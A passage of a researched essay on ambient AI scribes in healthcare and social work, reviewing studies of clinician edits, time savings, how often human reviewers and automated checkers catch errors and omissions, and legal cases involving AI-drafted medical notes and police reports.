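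Some edits also change clinical content rather than style. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, sorted 713 edits from 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Tests, procedures and other orders featured in 40.0% of the edits, symptoms in 30.3% and medication in 27.3%, while only 7.2% concerned tone or degree of certainty. One edit changed a dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra from "one pump" to 500 mg.

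But a doctor who changes a clinical fact may be adding a dose she never said aloud rather than correcting the software. Guo and colleagues had no audio and did not check whether the draft or the final version was right. They acknowledge that the edits alone can't show why a clinician made them.

Clinicians also differ in whether they mostly add or delete text. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a study of 248 drafts, doctors added about eight words for every one they deleted, and in at least half of the drafts they deleted nothing. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), which covers 62,811 sections of notes, clinicians deleted more sentences (216,199) than they added (165,939). A single edit rate doesn't show this difference, so vendors would do better to report additions and deletions separately.

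*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) identifies 28 clinicians (13.5% of the total) who on average removed about eight times as many everyday terms as the moderate editors, probably because they restructured whole drafts. Like the social worker who spent her time making her tool's language humane, they may still have left false statements in place.

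There is also some evidence that editing may not improve a note much. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested an AI system that interviews patients and drafts a note for a physician to approve. In simulated cases, the physicians often edited the notes, mainly to shorten them. An independent panel found no significant improvement after the edits in measures such as how appropriate the diagnoses were. The panel judged the quality of care, not the accuracy of the record, so the physicians may still have removed factual errors that didn't affect its ratings.

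### What would separate a correct draft from an unread one

Untouched drafts are common elsewhere too. In Harvey, Morita and colleagues' *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a 2026 account of a pilot in Hawaii, clinicians reported that 21.1% of 494 rated notes had needed no editing. This figure reflects their opinion of the drafts, and someone who had only skimmed a note would probably also say it needed no editing.

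The Swedish records are even harder to interpret. In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026) had to exclude 138,196 notes from their analysis because the recorded editing time was zero. Clinicians may have used these notes unchanged, corrected them later in the medical record system, or thrown them away.

A later audit could settle whether physicians read the drafts they left unchanged. Suppose UC Davis had kept the audio for its 143 unchanged drafts. If physicians had not read them, these drafts should be as faulty as the rest, and about eight (5.3%) should contain a serious error. The chance of finding no serious errors would then be about one in 2,400. If physicians had read every draft and left only the good ones unchanged, an auditor should find almost no serious errors. Even an audit this small would therefore be informative.

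Other data are cheaper to collect but less conclusive.

| Record | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Time the draft was on screen | Two seconds is too short to read 300 words | Three minutes might be reading or a phone call |
| Whether she opened the transcript or played the audio | She compared the draft with something other than her memory | She may have remembered the visit well enough without it |
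| Type of edit | Whether she corrected a dose or moved a heading | Which errors she missed |
| Audit of the signed note against the audio | Which errors remain | How carefully she read the parts that were right |

Researchers have begun to sort edits by type automatically. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) separates changes that most clinicians would make to the same draft, such as adding a missing consultation, from those that reflect personal preference. An edit rate based only on the first kind would better indicate the draft's quality. It still wouldn't show what share of errors the reviewer catches, because an error she overlooks leaves no edit to classify.

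To measure the catch rate, an auditor needs the audio, the original draft and the signed note. She can use the audio to find the errors in the draft, then check which ones remain in the signed note. Many services don't keep all three. The Swedish scribe, for example, processes audio live and never stores it. A service could ask for consent to keep a small random sample of recordings for a few weeks, which would intrude on far fewer people than keeping them all.

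The UC Davis team suggests tracking the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes over time for early signs that physicians are becoming less vigilant. This is more sensible than ranking physicians against each other, since each person's style stays roughly constant. But a rise in unedited notes could equally mean that the vendor has improved the product, so a manager should audit some of the notes before drawing a conclusion.

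### How much time scribes save

The largest study of time use covers 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions, 1,809 of whom received an AI scribe. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, *JAMA*, April 2026) compared how the two groups' working time changed. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation than they otherwise would have, or about 10% less. Their total time in the record system fell by 13.4 minutes, and work outside scheduled hours didn't change significantly. Most adopters had chosen to use a scribe, so some of the difference may come from who signed up.

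A randomised trial reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) avoids that problem. Researchers assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to neither for two months. Physicians with Nabla spent 9.5% less time in each note than the control group. Those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The savings were 23 and 5 seconds per note, according to EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study*. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the saving per use was probably larger. If the 23 seconds is an average over all notes, Nabla would have saved about 78 seconds for each visit in which a physician used it.

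Physicians in both scribe groups reported "occasionally" finding clinically significant inaccuracies. A second randomised trial found a larger saving, about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

#### Perceived and measured savings

Users tend to think they save more time than the logs show. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), 86.5% of 252 physicians said that their AI scribe had reduced their documentation time. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) compares their answers with the record system's logs and finds no significant association between perceived and logged savings. A physician whose time hadn't changed still had a 31% predicted chance of saying that the scribe had cut it significantly. Even for a physician who had saved 20 minutes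 per scheduled hour, the predicted chance was only 42.5%.

The Hawaiian pilot had a similar mismatch. Of 79 clinicians, the number who reported spending at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic fell from 25 to six. But among frequent users, logged work outside normal hours fell by only 3.6 minutes a day, which wasn't statistically significant.

The UCSF researchers favour the explanation that people experience reduced mental effort as saved time. If so, the relief is real even when people save no time. The two minutes and the hour that social workers reported spending on checks should also be treated with caution, because tedious work can feel longer than it is.

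### Does the saving leave room for checking?

For a doctor who sees 16 patients in eight scheduled hours, the saving in the *JAMA* study comes to one minute per patient. That minute is left over after her usual checking, because time spent editing a draft counts as documentation time. She could therefore spend the whole minute on extra checking and be no worse off than before she had the scribe.

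A clinician can read about 240 words in a minute. She could use that minute to reread the medication list and the plan, which is probably the best use of it. But fifteen minutes of conversation produces a transcript of roughly 2,250 words, which would take more than nine minutes to read. Checking the note against the full transcript would take her about eight minutes more per patient than the scribe saves, or over two hours a day.

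In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases and rated them about as good as their own. They reported no significant time saving because they still had to verify each report in full. With only three physicians, this is weak evidence that full checking can offset the time saved by AI drafting.

Clinicians don't necessarily spend the saved time on checking. The *JAMA* study did not measure how they used it, but adopters saw about one extra patient every two weeks. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that some of the time may go to other tasks in the record system, including reviewing documentation for accuracy, because documentation time fell by 2.6 minutes more per eight hours than total time did. Even if clinicians spent that whole difference on checking, it would amount to about ten seconds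 for each of 16 patients, and the estimates are too imprecise to be sure that there was a difference at all.

### Whether anyone timed the review

The *JAMA* study, the UCSF comparison and the trial of Nabla and DAX Copilot all measured overall time on notes and did not time review separately. The UCSF measure, for instance, combines reading, editing and writing notes. In Singapore, Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) put observers in the consulting room for *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*. Documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, but this study did not separate reviewing the draft from editing it, copying it across or waiting for it to appear either.

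Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, timed the work that clinicians in 14 American emergency departments did on a note between the first draft and the signature. The median was 19.2 minutes for AI drafts and 18.4 for notes the same clinicians had written themselves, a difference that wasn't significant. But timing started only when the clinician typed or placed the cursor in the note, so it missed any reading before that. The researchers also did not assess accuracy.

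Many time records undercount reading because they stop counting when the user is inactive. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians in Stanford's emergency department spent a median of 152 seconds on documentation during a shift when they used a scribe, compared with 215 seconds when they didn't. The median note with a scribe was 8,628 characters long, or about 1,400 words, which would take around six minutes to read. These figures don't prove that physicians signed notes they hadn't read in full. The notes may contain templates and imported test results that nobody needs to reread, and the log stops counting after five seconds without activity. If a physician studies a paragraph for 20 seconds without touching the mouse, the log may record only five of them.

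Video avoids this difficulty. In a Toronto simulation, Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, filmed nine family doctors seeing actors with and without an AI scribe. They report that the scribe reduced documentation time by 69.1%, but they counted typing, handwriting and pasting, not reading. With the scribe, the time from the end of the conversation to the finished note rose from 155 to 209 seconds, an increase just short of statistical significance. Subtracting the typing and the wait for the draft from this time gives a rough estimate of how long the doctors spent reading.

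| Average seconds after the conversation | Without a scribe | With a scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 134.6 | 98.6 |
| Waiting for the draft | 0 | 28.7 |
| Everything else, including reading and scrolling | 20.6 | 82.0 |
| Total | 155.2 | 209.3 |

The best available estimate of a doctor's review time is probably about 80 seconds of reading, scrolling and pasting, not counting the typing she does to correct the draft. The doctors also scrolled for four times as long as they did without a scribe. But they knew four cameras were filming them, and may have read more carefully than usual. *For the record*, a review of the wider literature, notes that few researchers measure the work of editing, and cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes per draft.

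Even with better timing, a fall in editing time would be hard to interpret. The UCSF researchers expect editing time to fall as physicians come to trust their scribes and the scribes improve, and they would count this as a further time saving, but automation bias would produce the same fall. In the Swedish records, the median editing time was 93 seconds and did not drop significantly as clinicians gained experience, which is mildly reassuring. But Sanmark and colleagues, some of whom work for the vendor, calculated that median only from edited notes, so it could have stayed the same even if clinicians had gradually stopped editing some notes.

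## What experiments show about catching errors

Editing time can fall because an AI scribe has improved or because its users have stopped reading its drafts, and the logs look the same either way. Researchers can separate the two by planting a known number of errors in a draft and measuring the share the reviewer corrects.

When nobody knows in advance how many errors there are, a low count is ambiguous. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which clinicians reported errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer reported them in 24.4%. Either the clinicians missed most of the errors or the software flagged many things that weren't errors.

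Very few experiments have planted errors to test how well people check AI transcription. Rabotin and colleagues planted 20 errors in an interpreter's lines, but tested the scribes rather than the doctors who would review the notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion paper to their census, collected every published figure they could find on how well people detect errors in clinical text. None came from professionals checking drafts of their own conversations. The closest experiment used AI-drafted replies to patients' messages.

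### Twenty physicians and four faulty messages

Biro and colleagues, who also audited two scribes, ran this experiment for *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained significant errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

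- a misspelled medicine name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a reply that missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that put a child's symptoms down to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of two-thirds of the faulty AI-generated messages. At least 13 missed each error, and only five noticed the problem with a child's diagnosis. One physician corrected all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply.

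Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20%, or four physicians, must have edited the draft and left the error in. They would have satisfied a rule like the one in Dumfries and Galloway, where staff must edit every note, and a record of their edits would have made them look like careful reviewers.

The physicians' opinions of the tool did not match their performance. Nineteen found the drafts helpful, 18 trusted the AI's performance, 16 said it reduced their mental workload and 15 believed the drafts were safe to use. Yet at least 17 of the 18 who trusted the tool sent a patient an error. Their trust is understandable, because 14 of the drafts had no significant error and most physicians missed the errors in the other four. But because almost all the physicians trusted the tool, the survey can't show whether those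 who trusted it most also missed the most errors.

The catch rates are imprecise. If five of 20 physicians notice an error, the true share among similar physicians could be between about 9% and 49%. Catching the four errors also depends more on medical judgement than on memory of a conversation. Only the misspelled medicine looks much like a transcription error.

Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. They cautiously suggest that people don't miss omissions more often than other errors. This is evidence against the expectation that omissions are harder to find, but it is weak evidence about AI transcription. A doctor reading about a child's symptoms can work out from her training which advice is missing. If a draft about a home visit left out that the son said he wasn't sleeping, nothing in it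 would remind the social worker.

### Catch rates in other tasks

Reviewers did better in some other experiments. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), clinicians with the source documents beside them found 50.4% of the omissions in AI summaries. Fox and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 12 radiologists looked for words missing from radiology reports. The radiologists found 61.8% on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. A missing word often makes a sentence read oddly, so this task is easier than noticing that a whole remark is absent.

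For *MEDEC* (2024), a collection of clinical texts for testing error detection, two physicians judged whether each text contained an error. One was right about 81% of the time and the other about 69%. These figures include texts the physicians correctly judged error-free, so they don't show what share of the errors each physician caught. If half the texts contained errors, guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

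People whose only job is to look for errors seem to find many of them. Four radiologists annotated reports for *RadMatch* (2026), a method of grading AI-written radiology reports, without knowing which errors the researchers had planted. On reports with five to seven planted errors, they logged an average of 4.2. If every error they logged was planted, they found between 60% and 84% of the planted errors. They raised few false alarms, logging only three errors in 32 readings of reports that had none planted.

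The researchers meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists graded 71% of the fabrications as insignificant. A busy reviewer might well notice a fabrication like that and leave it in. If researchers counted only corrections, they would record it as a miss, so they should also ask reviewers what they noticed.

#### Experience helps, but only partly

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

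| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column effectively shows how often each group caught wrong suggestions. Very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced radiologists to overrule a wrong suggestion correctly, but they were still wrong in more than half of those cases. Without wrong suggestions in the test, the groups would have looked almost identical, with scores of about 80%. A manager who sees staff work only with good drafts can't tell who would catch a bad one.

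The radiologists were classifying images and, unlike social workers reviewing a transcript, had no memory of a conversation to check the suggestion against. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about giving AI transcription to newly qualified staff first just because they are comfortable with technology.

### Whether being in the room would help

A professional who took part in the conversation should catch some kinds of errors much more than one-third of the time. She would know, for example, that nobody had mentioned suicide. Five of the six emergency doctors whose discharge notes included an invented splint and dressing removed them, and the social worker caught the invented suicidal thoughts. The patient message simulation probably understates how often people catch fabrications this striking.

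Having been present for the conversation helps less when a misheard phrase sounds like something the mother might have said, or when the social worker has forgotten the remark. For these errors, a catch rate of one-third may be about right, or even too high, because checking is harder in real conditions than in the simulation. Significant errors appeared in 22% of the simulated drafts, while 5.3% of the AI scribe drafts in the UC Davis pilot had a serious error. Reviewers who encounter errors less often have less reason to keep looking. The physicians also reviewed 18 drafts, while a social worker may review that many every two days for years.

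Other differences from real practice could have led the physicians to catch more or fewer errors. They knew that researchers were studying them, which tends to make people careful. But no real patient would receive the replies, so the physicians faced no consequences for a mistake.

The one-third figure therefore shouldn't go into a formula for a council's records. A better experiment isn't hard to design. Murray and colleagues have already filmed family doctors who saw actors playing patients and then finished notes with an AI scribe. Researchers could do the same, but plant a fabrication, an omission and a misheard word in each draft before the doctor opened it. They could give half of the doctors two minutes to check and let the rest take as long as they liked.

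Such a study would need only about 93 planted errors in each group, or 31 doctors with three errors each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50% and 70%. In practice, the groups would have to be somewhat larger, because a doctor who misses one error is more likely to miss another. Measuring omissions and fabrications separately would require about three times as many doctors.

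### Why listening again may not expose an error

A social worker who doubts a sentence in the transcript can play back the recording, if one exists. But having read the transcript may prime her to hear its wording, even if the speaker said something else.

Listeners fill in some of what they hear. In 1970 the psychologist Richard Warren replaced a speech sound in a recorded sentence with a cough. Of 20 listeners, 19 said that no sound was missing, and the other misidentified which sound was missing. They heard the complete word because they knew from the rest of the sentence what it should be.

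A transcript strengthens a listener's expectation of what the audio says. Harrington and colleagues cite Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), who found that seeing an existing transcript significantly affected what people heard in forensic audio. Suppose a boy says "gum" and the software writes "gun". His social worker reads "gun", then plays the clip to check, listening for that word. The two words differ by one consonant, so if the recording is poor, she may hear what she expected. She will then be more confident in the error than before she checked, and she can truthfully tell a court that she listened to the audio.

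Lange and colleagues (2011), also cited by Harrington and colleagues, found that information about the circumstances of a recording affected how people heard the speech on it. A social worker who already believes that a father is violent could therefore mishear an unclear sentence even without an AI transcript. Her knowledge of the family helps her spot nonsensical phrases, but it may also make her too ready to accept damaging ones.

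Both studies concern forensic recordings, which are often unclear. On a clear recording, the sound rules out most wrong readings, so priming should matter less, though it may not disappear. Harrington's team had excellent recordings and still missed errors in its early rounds of checking. The three linguists corrected the software's output one after another, so some errors may have survived every round, and the system may have made more mistakes than the 1,341 they counted.

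Transcribing from scratch avoids this problem, but few services have time for it. In *The Effects of Automatic Speech Recognition Quality on Human Transcription Latency* (2016), Gaur, Lasecki and colleagues found that workers recruited online saved time by correcting a machine transcript only if its word error rate was below about 30%. Most current systems do far better than that on clear speech, so correcting should normally be faster. The experiment was about speed, though, and a fast correction can still leave "gun" in the transcript.

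When a particular sentence matters, a service can limit priming by asking a colleague who hasn't seen the transcript and knows nothing about the family to listen to ten seconds of audio and write down what she hears. If she writes "gum", or says she can't make it out, the record shouldn't contain "gun" without a warning. This check takes a few minutes, but someone has to suspect the sentence first.

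### Linking each sentence to its source

Some tools let the reviewer click a sentence in the draft and see the part of the transcript it came from. She can then check an unexpected disclosure in seconds instead of searching a 9,000-word transcript.

The best-known similar test was in legal work. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Norkute and colleagues in which highlighting the source text significantly increased legal experts' trust in AI summaries and reduced their editing time. Accuracy would also improve if the experts trusted the good summaries more and the bad ones less, but a rise in average trust doesn't establish that. Reviewers have little need for more trust, since 18 of 20 physicians in the patient message simulation already trusted the tool.

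Links also help with only some kinds of error. A link can quickly expose an invented sentence, because the sentence has no proper source. If a word was misheard, the link leads to a transcript containing the same word, so it helps only if it also plays the audio. Links don't help reviewers find omissions, since there is no sentence to click on.

Farzi and colleagues also try to catch omissions. Their prototype is for lawyers who work with depositions, which are records of sworn testimony taken before a trial. An AI model first extracts the key facts from the deposition, with the page and line for each. The software then compares these facts with the summary and lists those that are missing or only partly covered. It also marks claims that the cited passage doesn't fully support. In one example, the summary mentions a $10 million life insurance policy, but the cited testimony supports only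 the amount.

Farzi and colleagues set up the prototype with nine depositions averaging about 3,760 lines. It looks useful, since few lawyers would want to reread that much testimony to check a page of summary. But they present a demonstration and do not report a test with lawyers, so it is unknown whether the prototype helps people catch more errors, saves time or only reassures them. The list of omissions will also miss any fact the model fails to extract.

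### Practising on planted errors

Planted errors can also be used to train reviewers. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008) with a simulated industrial process and software that diagnosed its faults. Of the 24 participants, those who saw wrong diagnoses during training later looked up more of the information needed to verify the software's advice. The researchers concluded that the training reduced complacency but might not eliminate it.

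This is good evidence that people check more after they have seen a tool fail. It is weaker evidence about how many errors they catch, because people can look something up and still not notice that it is wrong. The participants could also look up everything they needed, whereas a social worker whose council has deleted the audio has no way to identify a misheard word, even if she suspects an error.

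The method would be easy to adapt. A council could record two actors playing a mother and son, let staff watch the visit, and give them a draft with an invented disclosure, a missing remark and a statement assigned to the wrong person. A trainer would then show them what they had missed. Reviewers don't get that feedback in ordinary work, because they learn only about the errors they catch. Repeating the exercise a few months later with a different visit would show whether the training had lasted.

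### Automated second checkers

Vendors increasingly use a second AI model to check the first one's draft notes against the transcript and flag problems for the reviewer. The second model doesn't get tired, and it can go through every word of a transcript that a doctor has no time to open.

AI checkers are good at judging what a note contains. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which an AI checker with access to patients' records agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. Checkers are worse at noticing omissions, as the team found in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. The team built 500 pairs of notes, each with a complete note and a copy with one change. The change removed a fact in 298 copies and added or altered one in 202. A working checker should score the faulty copy lower, and one that guesses will do so half the time.

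Eight simple checkers ranked the pairs correctly 79% to 94% of the time when the copy had added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it had left content out. Since a real reviewer has just one note, the team also counted how often each checker flagged individual notes. The checker that did best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, so its flags were almost useless for detecting omissions.

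The team also tested a checker that its company, Composo, uses commercially. Under the checker's instructions, omissions did not count as errors, and deleting that line didn't help. When the team told the checker to look for clinically significant omissions, it flagged 25.6% of the notes that had one, but also 12.1% of the complete notes. A buyer whose vendor promises an automated check has reason to ask whether it looks for omissions and how often it finds them.

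#### Turning omissions into questions with answers

Fox and colleagues think checkers fail because the question "Is anything missing?" gives them nothing to look for. The remedy is to first list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each is in the note. A social worker does the same when she writes down the main risks before opening a draft.

| Checker | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | What the reviewer receives |
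|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple checker | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
| Lists and checks facts in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact and its severity |
| Lists and checks facts in one step | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score |

The one-step version costs about five cents a note and the separate-step version 45 cents. For critical omissions, detection rates rise to 58.9% for the one-step version and 39.7% for the separate-step version. The separate-step version may still be worth the higher price, because a doctor can follow a prompt like "check whether the note records the clindamycin allergy" in seconds, while after a low score she has to go back to the whole transcript.

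Both methods nearly always miss a fact that is missing from its proper section but appears elsewhere in the note. The one-step checker flagged four of 57 such notes, and the other flagged none. A doctor who reads the whole note may still find an allergy that is missing from the allergy section, but one who checks only that section won't.

Both checkers also behaved differently on notes from commercial scribes. The team ran them on 261 notes from its census, 87 with a verified omission and 174 with no verified error. The one-step checker flagged 85.1% of the notes with omissions, but also 44.2% of those with no verified error. A stricter version flagged 32.2% and 5.2%, respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the census had not counted.

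About 15% of the census notes had a verified omission. At that rate, about 154 of every 1,000 notes would have omissions. The stricter checker would flag 50 of those and about 44 of the other 846 notes, so roughly half of its flags would be right. The remaining 104 notes with omissions would reach the doctor unflagged.

False alarms take up reviewers' time and may teach them to ignore flags. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025) tested a way to reduce false alarms in automated proofreading of 1,000 radiology reports. Adding one step to extract the relevant text and another to verify each suspected error cut the number of reports that needed human review from 192 to 88, without any loss in error detection. This saves reviewers' time, but it doesn't show that they correct more errors.

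#### Whether people catch more with the flags

Few researchers have tested the checkers with people. Fox and colleagues did not give their flags to reviewers. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes another checker but leaves it to a later study to test whether flags help clinicians correct errors.

Bedi and colleagues tested this on a small scale. Their tool, CARE, marks sentences in an AI summary that the source doesn't support, and sentences in the source that look important but are missing from the summary. To decide how much to flag, the team tries a series of thresholds on documents whose errors it has already labelled. It keeps the thresholds that, with 95% confidence, leave no more than 15% of omissions unflagged on average, then picks the one that gives reviewers the least to read.

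In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians found 50.4% of omissions on their own and 60.3% when they used a tool that flags omissions. Reviews with the tool took no longer. Including omissions that only the tool flagged raises the second figure to 79.0%, but how many of those would have been caught depends on what clinicians would have done about the flags.

Even a rise of ten percentage points without extra time is encouraging, and it is the best evidence here that an aid can help people find more errors. But only three clinicians took part, and they reviewed documents, not their own conversations. CARE can also flag a lot of text. On transcripts of medical consultations, it marked an average of 15 out of 52 source sentences as possible omissions. For long hospital discharge summaries, it marked 236 out of about 359, so a doctor checking every flag would have to read most of the source.

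Another risk is that a reviewer who has a checker reads less carefully herself. Let *f* be the share of omissions that the checker flags and *h* the share of the unflagged ones that she finds. If she corrects everything it flags, then:

catch rate = f + (1 − f) × h

Suppose that, of all omissions, she finds half without help and her new checker flags 32.2%, as the stricter version did on the census notes. The table is based on the assumption that the flagged omissions are no easier for her to find than the others.

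| Share of unflagged omissions she finds | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|
| 50%, as before | 66% |
| 26% | 50% |
| 20% | 46% |
| None, because she reads only flagged notes | 32% |

If a reviewer keeps reading as she did before, the checking tool raises the share of omissions she catches from 50% to 66%. But if she starts to assume that an unflagged note is safe, and finds fewer than about 26% of the omissions left in those notes, the record ends up worse than without the tool. A service that buys such a tool should therefore plant a few omissions the tool is known to miss and see whether anybody still finds them.

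## What happened when errors passed review

Researchers who plant errors in an experiment know which ones a reviewer missed, but an error that gets past review in ordinary work stays in the record until somebody compares the record with other evidence. Few such errors have become public, and some of the best-documented cases involve closely related tools rather than AI transcription itself.

### A false diagnosis in London

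In 2025 a man in London was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he didn't have diabetes. *Fortune* reported that an AI tool called Annie had written a summary for his medical record that included an invented diagnosis of type 2 diabetes and a hospital at "456 Care Road" in "Health City". Annie summarises medical documents, not conversations, but much as with an AI scribe, an employee had to check its draft before it was added to the record.

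The employee checked it and noticed that it was wrong. By the NHS's account, the employee then got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. A prompt to choose which version to keep might have prevented this, but more careful reading would not have. The NHS attributed the mistake to a one-off human error. Much as Elish would predict, that explanation leaves out the software, whose output included a made-up hospital. The patient bore the consequences, which were small because he knew he wasn't diabetic, but an emergency doctor treating him while he was unconscious would not have known.

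Clinicians at Kaiser Permanente in Oakland, California, say that Abridge's AI scribe often drafts inaccurate notes, which they have to correct and which may miss clinical nuances, according to OECD's *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals* (2026). That entry is a weak source because an AI system wrote it. The errors that clinicians corrected are also evidence that review can work, though it takes time.

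### No ruling yet on an AI scribe's error

A search found no court rulings on an AI scribe's error. It did not cover regulators' disciplinary decisions, which may include such a case. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer at a consulting firm, told Healthcare Dive that the absence of public malpractice cases over AI scribes "doesn't mean there are zero". Such lawsuits can take a long time, and many end in private settlements.

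A patient who wants to prove that a note is wrong also needs evidence. In *Raphael v. Mantei*, a trial court in Washington state considered whether a patient has a right to the scribe's recording. Gail Renee Raphael had asked for the audio of a spring 2026 video appointment in which her physician said she was withdrawing as Raphael's doctor. State law gives patients access to their health information, but exempts information that a provider compiles solely for administrative purposes. Henry reports in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* that the court ruled on 7 August that the recording was exempt because the clinic used it to help write the record.

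The American Medical Association supported the clinic, comparing the recording to dictation and handwritten notes. All three help a doctor write the final note, but unlike dictation, this recording contains the patient's words as well as the doctor's. If a note misquotes her, the recording may be the only evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Under the ruling, the patient could not consult the audio, even if the clinic kept it and could consult it itself.

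The case was about access to the audio, not an error, and a trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts. The decision also left open whether a patient who sues for malpractice could obtain the audio during the lawsuit. The association wants to protect recordings from disclosure in lawsuits too.

Other lawsuits over AI scribes are about consent. Three patients filed *Washington v. Sutter Health* in April 2026, alleging that two health care organisations used Abridge to record conversations without clear notice, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI Lawsuit Highlights Importance of Patient Consent*. The patients could win even if every note was perfect, so a victory would not show whether the notes were accurate.

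A suit against Sharp HealthCare bears more directly on accuracy. *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent* reports that a patient named Saucedo found an entry in his record stating that he had been "advised" of the recording and had "consented". Saucedo alleges that this is false, but he attributes it to boilerplate wording rather than a misheard conversation, so even this case may not test how accurately the software transcribes speech. If the allegation is true, a reviewer could still have checked the entry from memory, because she would have known whether she asked for consent.

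### Police reports drafted from body camera audio

Axon, which makes body cameras, sells Draft One, software that drafts an officer's report from the camera's audio. The officer edits the draft and signs it. Prosecutors use police reports to decide whether to charge people. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association says in a California State Senate press release that police narratives too often "become the default truth".

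In 2024 prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told local police that they would not accept AI-written reports for the time being, after seeing one that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene. They objected in large part because an officer who certifies a report vouches for every detail in it, including any she overlooked. A defence lawyer can use an error she missed to question the rest of her evidence. This damages her credibility, and the prosecution may lose a sound case.

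California decided to allow the reports with conditions. The governor signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025. Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* calls California the first state to require officers to disclose such use publicly, though Utah has also passed a law on AI-written reports. California's law has four main requirements:

- every page must name the AI program and state that AI wrote the report fully or partly;
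- the officer must sign to verify that she reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct;
- the police agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report;
- the agency must also record who created the report and which footage the software used.

There is some doubt about which drafts SB 524 requires agencies to keep. The law firm LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI Assisted Police Reports* describes a duty to keep all drafts, but the text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, refers to the first draft. An agency that followed the narrower wording could delete the drafts between the first and the final report, which might show when a disputed sentence was added.

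The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that campaigned for the law, wants courts to be able to see which words came from the officer and which from the software. Before the bill passed, EFF accused Axon of deliberately designing Draft One to hide the difference, so that an officer who lied about what the AI wrote would be hard to catch. An Axon manager had said publicly that the company chose not to store original drafts because they would create more disclosure work for police and prosecutors.

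This worry has some basis. Hertfordshire Constabulary, which trialled AI report-writing, also used a language model to write witness statements. This reduced officers' work but added to that of the force's disclosure officer and the Crown Prosecution Service, because they had to disclose every version of each statement. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that a service should count the work a tool creates for other people. The extra work is a reason to budget for disclosure, but a poor reason to delete the drafts, since that would save work by removing evidence.

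The law also protects officers by treating only the official report as their statement, according to the official digest on CalMatters, a news site. If the software writes that a suspect ran and the officer changes this to "walked", the defence can ask why she changed it but can't treat "ran" as her earlier account. This seems right, because she never said the suspect ran.

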